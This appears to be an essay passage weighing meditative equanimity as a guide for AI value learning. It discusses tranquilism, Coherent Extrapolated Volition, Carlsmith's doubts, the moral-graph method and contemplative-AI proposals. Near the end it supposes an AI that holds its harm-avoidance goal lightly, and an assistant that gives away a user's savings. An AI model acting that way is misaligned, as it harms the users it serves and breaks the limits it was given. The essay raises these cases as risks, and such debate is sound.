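One of Gloor's examples illustrates the disagreement with hedonism. Someone is lying comfortably in bed at three in the morning. She could get up, walk through the cold for a minute and have two hours of the most intense pleasure of her life, which she would then forget. A hedonist would say she misses something very good by staying in bed, but Gloor thinks staying is perfectly fine if she is content.

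Reports like Torges's seem to support Gloor. People who think more pleasure is always better can point out that those who have experienced bliss want more of it. Torges had experienced both bliss and equanimity, and he preferred equanimity, which didn't make him want more. He argues that if equanimity were just an unusual pleasure, then because it is better than bliss, it should produce an even stronger urge to spread it.

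Michael St Jules points out a gap in that argument in a comment on the essay, which is that wanting and enjoying don't always go together. In some experiments, drugs that suppress the brain chemical dopamine made people want cocaine less without making it any less pleasant. A hedonist can therefore say that equanimity is a great pleasure that doesn't involve wanting. Another commenter, Teo Ajantaival, also prefers equanimity to chasing bliss, but reports feeling bliss without any urge to spread it.

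Torges's report doesn't quite fit tranquilism either. If his bliss and equanimity were both free of craving, tranquilism implies that they were equally good, yet he found equanimity better. Gloor could reply that the bliss contained a little craving, as the wish for more suggests. This is plausible, but it adds an assumption to the report.

Even a convinced tranquilist needn't tell the stranger that her promotion is worthless. Gloor's theory covers only the value of experiences and leaves open whether achieving one's goals also matters. When critics bring up the joy of holding a newborn child, Gloor answers that much of its appeal comes from what it means in the parent's life. The theory also doesn't support Torges's sense that nothing needs to change, because an observer's calm doesn't make other people's cravings any less bad for them.

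Gloor concedes that introspection may lead different people to different conclusions. People who are often motivated by happy anticipation, or who seldom have strong cravings, may find tranquilism less convincing. If minds differ in this way, Lena's discovery that wanting things was making her miserable could be true of her but not of the stranger.

### Who reaches these states, and who taught them

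People who find long silences unbearable seldom go on to practise for thousands of hours. Suppose half of all people would prefer deep equanimity to being driven, and one in ten of them practises long enough to reach it, compared with one in fifty of the rest. Five out of six people who reach it will then prefer it, although the population is evenly split. One reader thanked Torges for giving them hope after a bad first retreat. If people like that reader give up, reports from those who know the state will not include their views.

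Training also gives meditators the words they use to describe their experience. Buddhist teachers explain suffering as craving, Gloor drew on Buddhist ideas, and Torges describes his experience in the same terms. His agreement with Gloor's theory is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from someone who had never heard of the theory or of Buddhist teaching. Some evidence comes from outside the tradition. People with pain asymbolia, a rare neurological condition, say that they feel pain but aren't bothered by it, and Epicurus described the goal of a happy life as an undisturbed soul. Together these make it more credible that pain and suffering can separate, but they don't show that contentment is as good as bliss.

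Meditators also disagree about where practice leads. A commenter on the essay says that the Thai forest tradition understands having no self completely differently from the Burmese tradition, and that meditation can make people more alive and more able to act. Designers who consulted only people like Torges at his calmest might build an assistant that leaves the world alone, while following this commenter's advice would produce a more active one.

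Dawn Drescher spent 2025 in a state that felt very equanimous and loved it. But Drescher also loved feeling driven, and deliberately cultivated a more energetic state towards the end of the year. In that state, equanimity "doesn't sound super convincing". Martin's interviewees similarly tended to prefer whichever state they were in. Drescher also interviewed M.E. Thomas, who has reportedly always been equanimous and who lists drawbacks such as paralysis over decisions, poor memory and trouble relating to other people.

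### States that spread

Drescher adds that equanimity is easy to leave if the people in it don't care about equanimity. Another commenter takes this idea much further. In humans, the most pleasant states and the most motivating ones can differ, since a compulsion can be strong without being enjoyable. Future minds may be capable of far stronger states of both kinds. One of them might enter a state that makes it want only to continue and spread that state, and never come out. The future could then fill with the states that spread best, while the best experiences are lost.

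The commenter calls this speculative, but a value learner could make the same mistake on a small scale today. Suppose 100 people are in a calm state that they feel no need to mention, and another 100 are in an exciting one. Each person in the exciting state persuades one new person a year to try it, and the recruits do the same. After five years, 3,200 people are in the exciting state. A learner that counted requests would rate the exciting state 32 times as popular as the calm one, even if it felt worse.

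The number of people who recommend a state can overstate or understate its appeal. Selection exaggerates how many people would like equanimity, but some who like it may not say so because they feel no urge to spread it.

### What people would want if they knew more

Instead of counting reports, a designer could use everyone's extrapolated volition, meaning what they would want if they knew more, thought more and were closer to the people they wish they were. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed this as the goal for a superintelligent AI. Like Railton's Lonnie, people can ask for the wrong thing. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is to take box B.

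For humanity as a whole, the AI would also consider what people would want if they had grown up further together, and it would act only where their wishes agreed. Yudkowsky writes that the result of this calculation can be unpredictable ("spread"), contradict itself ("muddle"), or be hard to explain to the person as she is now ("distance"). If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI shouldn't guess.

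The best argument for including deep meditation in this process is that it may teach people about themselves. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes this comes from the goodness of his heart. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change his mind. Meditators say they learn to watch their motives in a similar way. Lena might have learned on retreat that she was working because she was afraid.

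But three months of silent practice may change a person's character, which reading a printout does not. Yudkowsky would allow changes of character that the person wants. In another example, Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but also wishes he hated nobody, so the AI should give weight to what a less hateful Fred would want. By the same reasoning, meditation belongs in the extrapolation of someone who wishes she were less driven. It doesn't obviously belong in Drescher's, or in the stranger's if she likes being ambitious. Different people's extrapolated wishes might then never agree on how much ambition is good.

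Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so a majority vote doesn't settle such disagreements. This could give a small group of meditators considerable influence if their outlook is settled, though people who are wrong often have settled convictions too. Extrapolation is meant to remove convictions that rest on factual mistakes, such as a belief that strangers are sending messages through the radio, but it wouldn't obviously remove a conviction that peace is better than success.

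One of Yudkowsky's safeguards is very useful here. As an extrapolated wish becomes harder for the present person to understand, its power to start things should fade faster than its power to stop them. Suppose our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to make people today fill their lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying it. Applied to meditation, the rule would let transformed people's values count against closing every monastery or wiping out the human capacity for equanimity, but it wouldn't let those values be used to push the stranger to meditate.

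Yudkowsky also thinks that ordinary helpers should never go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting what a friend would want beyond that and are too fond of meddling. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. Yudkowsky makes an exception for a superintelligence, but assistants like Lena's are much more like a well-meaning friend than a superintelligence.

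### Carlsmith's doubts

Yudkowsky would let people's own wishes decide how those wishes are extrapolated. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that this or any other method can pick out one process with real authority. He imagines a machine that produces bliss. Its regular users come to think that time in it is the highest good. They may have discovered how good it is, or they may have become addicted. Carlsmith asks whether an idealised version of you would have used the machine, and the same question arises for a long retreat.

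Giving everyone's idealised self full information wouldn't avoid the question. A fully informed self might be too alien for the person to trust, and its values might depend on the order in which it learned things. Rosati and Sobel raise similar objections.

Using people's present wishes is also problematic, because they may be torn or mistaken about meditation. Using their idealised wishes is circular, like using the best voting system to choose the best voting system. It also rules out very little. A process that turned someone into a fanatic would probably leave her convinced that it had shown her the truth, and Carlsmith concludes that "self-ratification is too cheap".

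Carlsmith considers the hope that many reasonable processes lead to similar results, which is realistic for some values. Nearly every well-informed version of Lena would presumably oppose torture whether or not she meditates, so that conclusion doesn't depend on whether meditation is a trustworthy guide to her values. But her possible selves are most likely to disagree about ambition and peace, and the assistant needs an answer about those.

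Carlsmith thinks people have to choose which of their hypothetical selves to trust, and that they partly create themselves by choosing. Lena can choose to trust the version of herself who meditates. But she can't make that choice for the stranger, who has a different set of possible selves and may trust none of the ones who meditate.

### Asking people which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) replace imaginary selves with real people. They tested their method on 500 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked a hard question for a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what they would pay attention to in answering it, and summarised the result on a "values card". Participants who began with a slogan like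 "Abortion is murder" had to say what they looked for in their own choices.

GPT-4 also wrote stories about people who moved from one card's value to another's, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. Under the researchers' narrow definition, value A is wiser than value B in a given situation if someone who learns to choose by A no longer needs B, for instance because A clarifies what was important about B or balances it with other concerns. When most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew a link from the less wise value to the wiser one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links.

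To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, in which a link from a highly ranked value counts for more. If each value links to at most one other, a simple version is

score(v) = 1 + 0.85 × (sum of the scores of the values that link to v)

Suppose three common values, each with a score of 1, link to value B, and B links to value C, which only five meditators proposed. B scores 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55, and C scores 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 ≈ 4.02. C scores highest, although it has only one incoming link and B has three. In an ordinary vote among 500 people, the meditators' five votes would have made no difference.

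In the trial, the researchers found 60 conversations in which a participant said she had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value among them, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This result is encouraging for minorities with relevant experience, though it concerns only one value, which most Americans would understand without having been in that situation.

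A meditator's value would be harder to pass on. Suppose Lena's card is about noticing when the wish to succeed comes from fear. Many people who have never meditated could read a story about a frightened, overworked manager who learns to do this and agree that she became wiser. But if the card is about seeing that nothing needs to change, it can't replace the old value for a parent with a sick child, who can't stop letting worry for the child guide her choices. Klingefjord and colleagues would call this a shift in focus rather than a gain in wisdom, and most participants would probably reject it.

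The moral graph therefore gives transformed values as much influence as people who haven't been transformed are willing to grant them. This would exclude most delusions, but also any real insight that takes years of practice to recognise, and the method cannot distinguish between them.

The stories are a weak point, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A fair test would show a second group the same change in reverse, for example a story about someone who leaves equanimity because she misses being driven, as Drescher did. If majorities approved of both stories, the graph would contain a loop, which the method cannot resolve. For such cases, the researchers suggest separate models for different people or an ordinary vote.

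About 89% of participants, including some whose value didn't win, thought their value had ended up in a fair place. But all the participants were American, and the researchers don't know how well the method would work in countries with very different cultures.

### Putting the insights into the AI

All these methods wait for people to approve a value before a model acts on it. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, make the strongest case for building contemplative insights into AI directly. (Later versions have the title *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*.) They argue that outside controls will fail once AI becomes much more capable than the people checking it, so an AI needs a way of seeing the world from which good conduct follows. They take four principles from Buddhism:

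- Mindfulness: the AI keeps watch on its own processing and notices when a harmful subgoal appears.
- Emptiness: it treats every goal, belief and value as an approximation that depends on context.
- Non-duality: it stops drawing a strict boundary between itself and others.
- Boundless care: it cares about the flourishing of all beings without favourites.

Their design for mindfulness is the most concrete. One layer of the system models the world, a second models what the system is attending to, and a third models how aware it is of its own attention. Each higher layer can adjust how much weight the layer below gives its observations. If the system became absorbed in a bad subgoal, the higher layers could detect this and redirect it, much as a meditator notices that her mind has wandered. They cite evidence that language models can learn to predict their own answers better than an outside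 observer can.

They also tested the principles as prompts. GPT-4o's answers improved on AILuminate, a test of how safely models respond to hazardous requests, when it was asked to reflect on the principles, especially several at once. The later version reports an effect size (d) of 0.96, meaning the average score rose by almost one standard deviation, and an effect above 7 on cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

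A d of 0.96 is large, and a d of 7 is almost never seen in research on people. But d depends on how much results vary as well as on the size of the change. If a model cooperates in 50% of rounds without the prompt and 64% with it, and these figures usually vary by only 2 points between runs, the 14-point rise gives a d of 7. That result would show that the prompt works reliably, but not that it makes a model wise, since a wise player would also stop cooperating with someone who always cheats.

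A model told to care about all beings may answer more safely simply because someone told it to care. Before crediting Buddhism for the improvement, researchers would need to compare these prompts with equally long ones that asked for ordinary kindness and a second look at the answer. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and following a prompt is very different from having a changed view of the world. Sprigler (2026), in *Toward Contemplative LLM*, calls the evidence early and says it is still hard to assess systematically whether such principles help.

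Laukkonen and colleagues prefer these principles to moral rules because they think the principles describe reality and that morality can grow out of seeing reality clearly. They give the example of a climber so fixed on reaching the summit of Everest that he steps over an injured man. They argue that he couldn't dismiss the man's suffering so easily if he were fully present to it. Torges's report challenges this argument, because he was as present as he had ever been when he watched his friends die in his imagination, yet he felt no reflex to help.

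The researchers can answer that this is why they include boundless care. But then their moral conclusions depend mostly on care, which is a value, and no description of reality seems to supply a value by itself. Hafenbrack's experiments are consistent with this, since people were more willing to make amends after loving-kindness meditation than after watching their breath. The researchers themselves say that contemplative insight doesn't guarantee moral behaviour, and that the link with compassion is strongest when training includes moral reflection.

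Emptiness without care could be dangerous. An AI that holds its goals lightly is less likely to pursue one of them regardless of the consequences, but it might hold "don't harm people" just as lightly. Non-duality raises a more ordinary problem for an assistant that manages Lena's savings. The savings are hers because people draw a firm line between her and everyone else, and an assistant that no longer drew that line might be too willing to give them away.

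Engineers don't need a meditator's word to test whether a self-monitoring layer catches harmful subgoals. If it does, it is worth having even if the Buddhist account of the self is wrong. But engineers have no similar test for whether the stranger would be better off caring less about her promotion.
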